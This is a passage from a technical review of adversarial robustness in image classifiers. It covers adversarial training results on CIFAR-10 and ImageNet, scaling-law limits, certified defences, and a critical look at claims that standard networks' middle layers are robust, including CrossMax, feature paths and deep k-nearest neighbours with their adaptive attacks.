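Robustness also needed a larger network. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had only two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks that learned the digits well under ordinary training classified every image as the same digit when trained against PGD. Their explanation is that a simple boundary may separate the training images, but a robust one has to separate the whole box of allowed perturbations around each image, which can require a much more complicated shape. Larger networks trained only on unaltered images gained resistance to one-step attacks but little resistance to other attacks.

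### From 44% to 74%

AutoAttack later put the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 44.04%. The next large gain came in 2019 from TRADES, which splits the loss into one term for accuracy and one for stability:

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the network's class probabilities and $D$ measures how much the perturbation changes them. A larger $\beta$ favours stability over clean accuracy. The stability term doesn't use the label, so it can also be applied to unlabelled images.

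The table follows the RobustBench figures for 8/255. All six networks are wide residual networks.

| Year | What changed | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | Larger network, better settings | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | The same network with extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
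| 2023 | 50 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 network still has the highest score on the leaderboard. A later entry added an operation to it and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation lowered the score to 73.10%, below the 2024 network's. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still starts from the 2023 recipe of ten PGD steps, the TRADES loss and millions of images from a diffusion model.

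That diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10, so its images add no new photographs. Their success suggests that the original 50,000 photographs contain more information about robust classification than earlier training extracted. This slightly weakens the explanation that robustness is limited by a lack of data, at least for CIFAR-10, although the generator's own biases also affect how it fills the gaps between photographs.

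Results are worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best network on RobustBench has 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% robust and 83.9% clean accuracy in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, while the best of the RobustBench ImageNet models that *VanillaBench* catalogued in July 2026 reached about 64% robust accuracy.

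Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary vision transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned web images. To reduce the computation, they trained mostly on shrunken images with two-step attacks, then finished with a short period at full size with three-step attacks. In a test on a smaller transformer, shrinking the images cut the computation to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points. The largest run still used about 12 times the computation of the previous best model. Increasing the model's size helped little without more data. On the standard ImageNet training set, a "huge" transformer was only 0.2 points more robust than a "large" one, but on a set ten times bigger the difference was 2.2 points. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) also applied adversarial training to CLIP and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures.

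### Would more computation be enough?

The 2024 CIFAR-10 record came from a study of how robustness grows with scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They then fitted the adversarial loss with a formula of the kind used for language models:

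$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. According to the fit, $N$ and $D$ should grow at about the same rate as the computing budget increases, and earlier record holders were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million weights scored 71.59%, while the previous record holder, with 267 million, scored 70.69%.

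The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The record network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations. The details of an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude are unreliable, and a better training method would change the constants, but the prediction is fair evidence that scaling up the 2024 method alone will not close the gap.

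Bartoldson and colleagues also asked why there should be a ceiling at 90%. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network, and got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have been right about the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. On the same assumption, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

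The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had removed any recognisable sign of the labelled class. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. With all 727 excluded, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for people is 96.46%. So a budget of 8/255 does not always preserve the true label, contrary to what its users had assumed, and a perfect classifier would score below 100% on this test.

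Three researchers from one team are a small sample, and they also misclassified some of the unaltered versions of these images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The 90.46% figure is also not a strict measure of human robustness, because the attack targeted the network, and one computed against a person's own visual system would presumably cause more errors. Nevertheless, the gap between 79% and 96% on valid images shows that the network still fails on many images that people can recognize. Reznik and colleagues' finding that robust networks disagree with people about generated images is consistent with this.

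### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate the same design would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* made this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench.

| Images and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to the same or a similar design | Mean gap to the best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 points | −12.01 points |
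| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 points | −7.71 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 points | −29.47 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 points | −17.88 points |

For about half of the networks, no one had published a result for the same design with standard training, so the comparison uses a similar design. Counting only exact matches changes the CIFAR-100 gap to −13.96 points and hardly affects the others. Only two networks beat their standard counterparts, by 0.4 points each. Transformers lose a similar amount of clean accuracy. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a loss of about 10% after comparing standard and adversarial training on ImageNet for three sizes of one transformer.

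Tsipras and colleagues offered an explanation in 2018. As *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, a standard classifier gains some of its accuracy from non-robust features. This can force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Suppose, for example, that one strong feature, which no attacker can change, agrees with the label in 95% of images. Thousands of faint features together identify the class almost perfectly, but an attacker can shift each one far enough to make it look typical of the other class.

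A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. To score 99% on unaltered images, a classifier must follow the faint features in at least four fifths of the cases where the strong one is wrong. But an attacker can create the same disagreement in the 95% of images where the strong feature is right. The classifier will then usually follow the faint features, so its robust accuracy can be no higher than 19%. This limit holds regardless of the classifier's size or the amount of training data.

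The example proves that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable, but photographs may not be like it. Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training photographs with different labels are 0.212 apart, and concluded that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. That distance is more than six times the budget, so some classifier is both accurate and robust on all those photographs. However, random samples from the example would also lie far apart, so distances between samples cannot show whether a trade-off is avoidable. Human performance is better evidence, because people classify ordinary photographs well and, by Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate, also classify about 90% of attacked ones correctly. The task itself therefore does not seem to limit robust accuracy to 74%.

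More data would not change the conflict between clean and robust accuracy in the example, but it does help on CIFAR-10, where giving WideResNet-70-16 extra photographs raised clean accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and robust accuracy by 8.7. Much of the measured loss in accuracy therefore comes from having too little training data.

Better training objectives can also improve both clean and robust accuracy. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports a loss function that beat TRADES on CIFAR-100 by 2.54 points of clean accuracy and 1.12 of robust accuracy, with the same architecture and no extra data. On ImageNet, *Generalist++* (2025) combined ordinary and adversarial training in a ResNet-50 and gained 1.46 points of clean accuracy and 0.92 of robust accuracy over adversarial training alone. These gains show that earlier methods lost some accuracy unnecessarily, but they are too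 small to show that adversarial training need not reduce accuracy at all.

Adversarial training with a very small perturbation budget can raise clean accuracy instead of lowering it, depending on the architecture. *RobustART* (2021) found that adversarial training at 0.5/255 on ImageNet raised the clean accuracy of transformers and of MLP-Mixers, which mix information between image patches without self-attention, but lowered that of convolutional networks. Combining a robust network with a more accurate one can also avoid the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The two RobustBench entries that beat the standard network's clean accuracy do this, with robust accuracies of 69.71% and 68.06%.

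### Why robustness needs more examples

Lee and colleagues also cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that adversarial training needs more data than standard training. A linear classifier shows why. Suppose each input has 3,072 values. In one class, each value has a mean of $+1$ or $-1$ according to a fixed pattern, and in the other class the signs are reversed. Every value also has random noise with a standard deviation of 4. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results and uses the average as its weights.

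With a single training example, the classifier is right on about 99.9% of new inputs, but its accuracy falls to about 2% if an attacker can change each value by 0.5. With 16 examples, its accuracy is above 99.9% in both cases. The weights learned from one example are mostly noise. The errors in these weights largely cancel on an ordinary input, but an attacker can match the sign of each error so that they add up. Averaging more examples shrinks the errors. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in a setting of this kind, every learning method, not just simple averaging, needs more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy, and that the gap widens as inputs get larger.

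More examples do not always help. Lee and colleagues followed the 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs that networks found hardest to learn. After the trainer reduced the size of the weight updates partway through adversarial training, the network began to classify the attacked versions of these photographs correctly, and its robust accuracy on test photographs dropped quickly. In standard training, test accuracy declined only slightly. Lee and colleagues infer that the network was memorising the hard photographs' labels. Removing hard photographs raised test accuracy under both kinds of training, but by more under adversarial training. Larger perturbations made the problem worse because they move photographs already near the boundary across it.

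Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, approach the same gap theoretically, proving an upper limit on how far robust error on new images can exceed robust error on the training images. This limit depends partly on correlations among the weights, which they penalise during training.

Adversarial training also takes more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The larger networks and extra images add further to the total.

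### Outside the trained budget

Adversarial training makes a network resistant to the kind of perturbations used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and it kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack within that limit. Accuracy dropped sharply once the changes slightly exceeded 0.3.

Robustness also suffers when an attack uses a different norm from the one used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) examines ten leading L∞-trained networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points for the worst case over several norms. Wang and colleagues took ImageNet networks trained only against L∞ attacks and tested them under L2 changes of up to 2 and L1 changes of up to 75.

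| Network | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L, a convolutional network | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| Swin-B, a transformer | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with a modified first stage | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' largest transformer | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Protection against one norm carries over to others, more so in networks that are more robust to begin with. L1 attacks, which can concentrate large changes on a few pixels, remain much more damaging. These figures don't reliably predict how a network will fare against an attacker who can crop the picture or project a pattern onto the object.

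### Guarantees instead of attacks

Certified defences replace attacks with a proof for each input. Two main kinds protect against L2 changes.

Lipschitz-bounded networks, such as Prach and Lampert's, restrict every layer so that the whole network has a Lipschitz bound of 1. For comparison, multiplying AlexNet's layer bounds gives 793,000. If the correct class's score leads by 0.8, no change to the input shorter than $0.8/\sqrt2 \approx 0.57$ can alter the answer, and verifying this takes only one pass through the network.

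Randomised smoothing leaves the network's design alone and changes how it is used. It makes many copies of a photograph, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and returns the network's most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the network says "cat" for a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, where $p$ is above one half. The smoothed classifier's answer is then certain to remain "cat" for every change shorter than

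$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$.

Take $\sigma = 0.25$ and 10,000 noisy copies, of which 9,900 come out as "cat". Statistics then gives 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least 98.6%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.986) \approx 2.2$, the certified distance is

$$0.25 \times 2.2 = 0.55,$$

slightly more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The proof considers the worst way in which the noisy copies labelled "cat" could be arranged, which is on one side of a flat boundary. A share of 98.6% puts that boundary 2.2 standard deviations from the photograph. An attacker who moves the photograph straight towards it has to cover the whole distance before "cat" loses its majority.

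The same arithmetic shows why this method cannot in practice certify large L∞ budgets. A change of 8/255 in every value has a length of 1.74. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies were classified as "cat", the certified distance at the same confidence would be $3.8\sigma$, so covering a length of 1.74 would require $\sigma$ to be at least 0.46. Noise of that size, about 117 steps out of 255, leaves little of a small photograph to recognise.

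Certified figures are therefore modest. Prach and Lampert's 61.7% on CIFAR-10 was for an L2 budget of 36/255, which covers a change of only 0.65 steps if every value moves equally. At 8/255 in L∞, RobustBench gives a proven figure for only one network. That figure is 32.24%, less than half the 73.71% measured for the best adversarially trained network. Most of that difference probably comes from the difficulty of proving robustness, not from attacks missing adversarial examples. Melamed and colleagues' stronger attack, for instance, lowered the top CIFAR-100 entry's score by 0.01 points.

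### The same architecture, trained differently

Adversarial training offers a cleaner test of whether architecture causes the vulnerability than comparing different designs does. Mądry and colleagues kept the same wide residual network and the same 50,000 photographs, and changed only the training. Accuracy under 20-step PGD on unseen photographs rose from 3.5% with standard training to 45.8% with adversarial training. A common architecture can therefore be far more robust on new photographs than standard training makes it.

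Adversarial training and 20 million generated images together raised WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy from 0% to 67.73%. On RobustBench, the slightly deeper WideResNet-34-10 reached 57.09% with the same loss function and no extra images. As a rough estimate from this comparison, adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement and the generated images for about ten points.

The result also holds beyond residual networks. The four ImageNet networks in Reznik and colleagues' study are two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained against three-step PGD at 4/255.

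| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The two large networks, one of each type, score within about two points of each other. ResNet-101 scores far lower, but it is also the smallest and had a shorter training schedule, so its design may not be the reason.

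Architecture still matters. A network can be too small to be robust, as the tiny MNIST networks were, and design changes can help a little. In 2023, a modified wide residual network raised the CIFAR-10 record from 70.69% to 71.07%, a gain of 0.38 points, compared with more than 40 from changing the training. Common designs may still be unable to match people, since no such network has come close on unseen photographs at 8/255. But Bartoldson and colleagues' fitted ceiling near 90% does not strongly support this limit, because people also scored about 90% on the same attacked images.

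## Claims that standard networks are robust in their middle layers

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Two groups have argued that ordinary training already produces robust features in the middle layers, which the output layer does not use directly. If they are right, the weakness of a standard network lies mainly in its last few layers, and a defender could avoid it by taking the prediction from an earlier layer.

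### Attacking one layer at a time

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 and froze its weights. They then trained a small classifier, called a linear probe, for every layer to compute ten class scores from that layer's output. Each probe's accuracy shows how well a simple rule can predict the class at that depth.

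Attacks on the network's final output at 8/255 caused only the probes on the last few layers to fail. The other probes lost little accuracy, and the probability of the attacker's target class rose only near the end of the network. If an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, a probe halfway through would usually still classify it as a dog. The workshop paper *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* describes the same effect and infers that deep networks have "more robust internal representations by default than previously thought".

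A second experiment by Fort and Lakshminarayanan counts against that inference. They aimed the attack at a single probe instead of the final output, and plotted the results for layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53. In each case the attacked probe's accuracy fell to 0%, while probes at distant layers kept most of theirs. So none of these layers withstands an attack designed for it. The experiments show that perturbations transfer poorly between early, middle and late layers of one network.

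### Twelve channels and CrossMax

Poor transfer could still help a defender, because an attacker may need a larger perturbation to fool many layers at once than to fool only the last. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a classifier on this idea and also changed the network's input.

Their network takes four versions of each photograph, reduced to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and enlarged again to a common size. Stacking these gives an input with 12 colour channels instead of three. Each version also gets random pixel noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The inspiration was the human eye, which constantly makes tiny movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution.

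To combine several predictors, such as the probes on different layers, they use a rule called CrossMax. Let $z_{ic}$ be the score that predictor $i$ gives class $c$. The rule subtracts each predictor's highest score, then each class's highest remaining score:

$$\hat z_{ic} = z_{ic} - \max_k z_{ik}, \qquad \tilde z_{ic} = \hat z_{ic} - \max_j \hat z_{jc}.$$

The final score for class $c$ is the median of $\tilde z_{ic}$ over separate networks, or the third-highest value over the layers of one network. Suppose three networks score a photograph of a cat, and an attacker has fooled the third completely.

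| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Network 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Network 3 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Average | 3.7 | 2 | 10.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 | −5 |

Averaging gives "truck" because one extreme score outweighs the others, while CrossMax gives "cat". A plain median would also have given "cat" here, but in tests on ten ordinary ResNet-18s at 4/255, the median alone had only 4% robust accuracy. Adding both subtractions in the order above raised this to 22%, and reversing their order lowered it to 0%.

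The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for models trained without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which runs two attacks in sequence and averages gradients over random draws.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy after both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 with multi-resolution input | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
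| The same, with CrossMax over its layers | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| Three of these, combined with CrossMax | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with CrossMax over its layers | 76.94% | 64.06% | 44.53% |

The 71.88% would have ranked third on the RobustBench leaderboard, where the best network has 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding model reached 48.16%, more than five points above the leaderboard's best.

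The last two columns differ, apparently because of the random inputs. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe robust accuracy as the accuracy when the attacked images are run through the network again, and a fresh draw of noise can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The lower figures come from the usual rule, under which every attack must fail. The ResNet-152 figures come from 128 photographs, so 71.88% is 92 correct answers, with a standard error of about four percentage points. RobustBench does not accept models whose output changes from one run to the next.

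Little of this robustness belongs to a standard network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attribute about 40 points to the changed input, 10 to combining layers and 20 to combining three models. They also applied CrossMax to the layers of a ResNet-152 and a vision transformer without the multi-resolution input. The combined layers still had some accuracy at 5/255, whereas the last layer alone had lost nearly all of its accuracy by about 3/255. Combining layers therefore helped against the attacks they used, but far less than a reader would expect from the headline figure.

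### The re-evaluation, and an error in it

CrossMax is difficult to attack with gradients. Each class's final score is one predictor's value, either the median or the third-highest, minus a maximum from one other predictor. The score's gradient therefore passes through at most two predictors, even in an ensemble of 54 layers, and a small step can change which two they are. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this switching as a defence. They concluded from tests of the rule's variants that it very likely did not mask gradients.

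In November 2024, Zhang, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues instead attributed the high scores to severe gradient masking, caused by the randomness and by the way the predictions are combined. They reported that an adaptive attack left almost no robust accuracy. But *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that their attack had exceeded the perturbation budget.

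The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited each round's change to 8/255, but it measured that change from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. In Fort's replication, the total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and 20 rounds could take it to 160/255. A change that large can obscure the photograph with noise. Zhang and Tramèr both acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

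Fort then ran an adaptive attack, within the budget, against a stronger version of the defence than the one Zhang's team had attacked, which came from a public demonstration notebook. The preliminary result on CIFAR-100 was "over 20%", compared with the 46.29% that the 2024 paper had reported for a single model of this type.

The error invalidates the near-zero figure, and Fort is right that 20% on CIFAR-100 is far from zero. But the corrected test indicates that AutoAttack had overstated the defence's robustness, probably by a wide margin. It also contradicts the claim that the defence beat adversarial training on CIFAR-100, since the leaderboard's best network has about 42.7%. The 20% figure comes from one attack by the defence's own designer, so a better attack could lower it further.

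Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the model, because they change what people see. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, the audience looked at attacked pictures of a house and the sea and chose from a short list of classes. Most agreed with the model that the pictures showed a road and a mountain. Two selected pictures cannot show how often this happens, but Bartoldson and colleagues' count of invalid images confirms that it happens at 8/255. Excluding such images raised their measured accuracy by about six points, and a gain of that size would not be enough to support the original claim here.

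Fort and Lakshminarayanan used recognisable perturbations as evidence for their defence from the start. They proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people, and large attacks on their model did. One turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle. But they also got recognisable pictures from attacks on ordinary pretrained classifiers, just by writing the perturbation as a sum of coarse and fine patterns and adding jitter and noise. Blurring and averaging the gradient can therefore make an attack look meaningful. The multi-resolution model does both inside its input stage, so the look of the attacks is weak evidence about what its layers have learned.

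### Comparing feature paths

Sun and colleagues make the claim about standard networks more directly, because they don't change the network or its training. They start from progressive feedforward collapse, the observation that after long training, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average in the last several layers, not only the final one. An ordinary photograph should therefore stay close to its class average from layer to layer. An adversarial example starts near one class and ends near another, so it should not match either class well through all the layers.

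After training, they compute an average for each class $c$ at each residual block $l$. If $h_{c,i}^l$ is the feature vector of the $i$-th of $n_c$ training photographs, the class centre is

$$\mu_c^l = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} h_{c,i}^l\Big),$$

where Norm rescales a vector to length 1. The sequence of these centres through the network is the "feature path" of the class. For a new picture with features $h^l$, the method measures the cosine similarity to each centre and adds up the similarities over several layers with weights $\omega_l$:

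$$s_c^l = \frac{h^l\cdot\mu_c^l}{\|h^l\|\,\|\mu_c^l\|}, \qquad S_c = \sum_l \omega_l\, s_c^l.$$

If the largest $S_c$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the method treats the picture as adversarial and ignores the network's answer. Instead, layers 2, 3 and 4 each vote for the class with the nearest centre, and the method outputs the majority choice. If the largest $S_c$ is at least $\tau$, the method keeps the network's answer.

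Sun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of Auto-PGD at 8/255. The table shows their results for a standard ResNet-18.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.24% | 4.9% |
| Standard training with feature paths | 80.01% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training | 78.48% | 50.74% |

A ResNet-20 that did show the collapse gave similar figures, 82.77% and 44.17%, so the method does not seem to depend on tight clusters. Sun and colleagues conclude that classical networks are robust, and that their method offers a trade-off comparable to that of adversarial training, without its computation.

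The results in the last column, however, come from different kinds of test. The attack raises the loss at the network's usual output, which is the output being tested in the adversarially trained network. The feature-path method ignores that output whenever it flags a picture, and the attack does not try to avoid the flag or mislead the votes. The method therefore faced something closer to a transfer attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 86.0% against examples computed on a standard network of the same design. That test was easier for the trained network because the attacker used different weights, but it shows how much stronger a defence can look when the attack is aimed elsewhere.

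The method also relies on knowledge of attacks, although Sun and colleagues say it needs no prior information about them. They set $\tau$ to the value that best separates clean from adversarial pictures, and they picked layers 2, 3 and 4 because those layers classified adversarial test pictures best. Overfitting is a minor worry, since these are few choices for 10,000 pictures, and the layers chosen on ResNet-20 worked as well on ResNet-18. A more serious problem is that all the adversarial pictures came from one attack on the final output, and the probe experiments showed that which layers stay correct depends on which part of the network the attacker targets.

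### What an attacker would optimise

An adaptive attack has two ways to beat feature paths. It can let the method flag the picture and mislead the vote. For a wrong class $t$, the attacker would solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \sum_{l=2}^{4}\Big(s_t^l(x+\delta) - s_y^l(x+\delta)\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_c S_c(x+\delta) < \tau,$$

and stop once two of the three layers vote for $t$. Alternatively, it can keep the picture from being suspicious, by raising $S_t$ above the threshold while also making $t$ the network's ordinary answer. An evaluator would try both for all nine wrong classes.

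None of this needs new techniques. The vote and the threshold have no useful gradients, but the similarities behind them are smooth functions of the features, and the class centres are fixed vectors that a white-box attacker knows. Moving three layers together is harder than moving one, so the probe experiments do not show that accuracy would fall to zero. The 46.1% is an upper bound on the method's robust accuracy, and there seems to be no published attempt to lower it with an attack of this kind.

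### Nearest neighbours in hidden layers

An earlier defence built on the same idea, *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (DkNN; Papernot and McDaniel, 2018), did get such a test. For each picture it classifies, DkNN finds the 75 training pictures with the most similar features at every layer and looks at their labels, rather than comparing the picture with class averages. With four layers, that makes 300 neighbours. If 290 of them are sixes, the answer "6" has 10 neighbours with a different label. The credibility of the answer is the share of pictures in a held-out set that have at least that many neighbours whose labels differ from the picture's correct one. Low credibility is a warning that the training data do not support the prediction.

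The results looked much like the later ones. The table shows accuracy on attacked MNIST digits, house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The basic iterative method is close to PGD without the random start.

| Images | Attack | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | Basic iterative method | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 0.7% | 94.4% |
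| SVHN | FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | Basic iterative method | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | Basic iterative method | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 3.0% | 74.5% |

Papernot and McDaniel attribute the recovery to the early layers, where an adversarial example's neighbours mostly still belong to the true class. The recovery is largest for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is designed to find the smallest change that flips the final answer, not to disturb the earlier layers. An attack that is very efficient at changing the output can therefore have little effect on the layers before it.

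Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN against an adaptive attack, which altered an input until the network's first layer responded to it almost as it did to a training picture of another class. They assumed the later layers would then respond similarly. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits at a perturbation budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of house numbers at 0.1. Many of the altered pictures looked ambiguous or had visibly changed class, and Papernot and McDaniel took this as a sign that an attacker has to change a picture's meaning to defeat DkNN.

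Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) showed in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* that the attack had demanded too much. The input does not have to imitate one particular picture. It only needs enough neighbours of the wrong class, counted over all the layers. They chose $m$ training pictures $x_i$ from a target class and solved

$$\min_\delta\; \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\lambda} \sigma\big(\|f_\lambda(x_i) - f_\lambda(x+\delta)\|_2 - \eta_\lambda\big),$$

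where $f_\lambda$ is the output of layer $\lambda$ and $\eta_\lambda$ is the typical distance to the 75th neighbour there. A real neighbour vote jumps between 0 and 1 at that distance and gives no gradient. The function $\sigma$ replaces the jump with a steep slope, which is steepest at the edge of the neighbourhood. The descent therefore concentrates on training pictures that are about to gain or lose a vote.

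On MNIST, DkNN had 98.83% clean accuracy. At an L∞ budget of 0.2, the older adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 88.91% and the new one reduced it to 17.44%. At 0.3, the new attack reduced it to 0%. With no fixed budget, the new attack fooled DkNN on every digit at an average L2 distance of 2.16. This is close to the roughly 2 that Carlini and Wagner needed for undefended MNIST networks, although the networks and the attackers' goals differed.

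Credibility did better than the votes, but not well enough. Rejecting every answer with a credibility below 0.1 would cut clean accuracy to 91.15%, which is poor for MNIST, and would still accept 28% of the adversarial digits at a budget of 0.2, even though the attack was not designed to raise credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner nonetheless consider credibility a better warning than a network's own class probabilities. Later that year, *AdvKnn* (2019) presented another smooth substitute for the neighbour vote, which works with existing gradient attacks.

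Feature paths should be easier to attack than DkNN in one respect. Each class has a single fixed centre at each layer, so the attacker doesn't have to approximate a vote among thousands of training pictures.

### Readable is not the same as robust

In one example from Sitawarin and Wagner, the attack made DkNN classify a 6 as a 5, although most of the image's neighbours at the first layer were still sixes. The true class was therefore readable at that layer, but readability is a weaker property than robustness. A class is readable if some rule gives the right answer for the perturbations at hand, even if the experimenter chooses that rule afterwards. A robust classifier needs a fixed rule that gives the right answer for every perturbation in the budget, including those computed against that rule.

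Readability on its own is a very weak property. A person can read the true class from the pixels of nearly every adversarial example, and the pixels are the network's input. If an early layer preserves most of the information in the pixels, the class must be recoverable from that layer too, whatever the last layer outputs. Wang and Cullina (2026) face a related problem in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*. The method they extend attributes all fragility to layers that reduce the number of dimensions. The middle layers of convolutional networks usually have more dimensions than the input, so the method gives no information about them. Wang and Cullina therefore add a random projection to fewer dimensions, then measure how well the features support a robust classifier.

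Direct attacks on hidden layers also give little reason to think that those layers are robust. Yu, Gao and Xu found in *LAFEAT* that the hidden features of some supposedly robust models were surprisingly easy to attack, and they used those features to build a stronger attack on the whole model. Combining several fragile predictors is not a safe remedy either, because Yu, Gao and Xu found in another paper that testing with leading attacks considerably overestimates the robustness of ensembles trained to stop attacks from transferring between their members.

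The layer experiments still help explain how attacks work. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, perturbations computed on one wide residual network reduced the accuracy of a separately trained copy to 0.0%, while a perturbation aimed at the output of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ResNet-152 hardly affected probes halfway through the same network. The settings differ, but the results suggest that the weaknesses networks share depend heavily on the late layers. Disagreement between the middle and the end of a network can also serve as a practical detector, because it takes little compute to measure and can expose an attacker who does not know about the check.

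Even if Sun and colleagues' readout fails, ordinary training may have learned features good enough for a robust classifier. To test this, a researcher could freeze the early and middle layers of a standard network, add new final layers, and train only the new layers against white-box attacks on the complete system. High robust accuracy on unseen photographs would mean that Sun and colleagues are right about the features. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the new layers might be too small or the training too weak.
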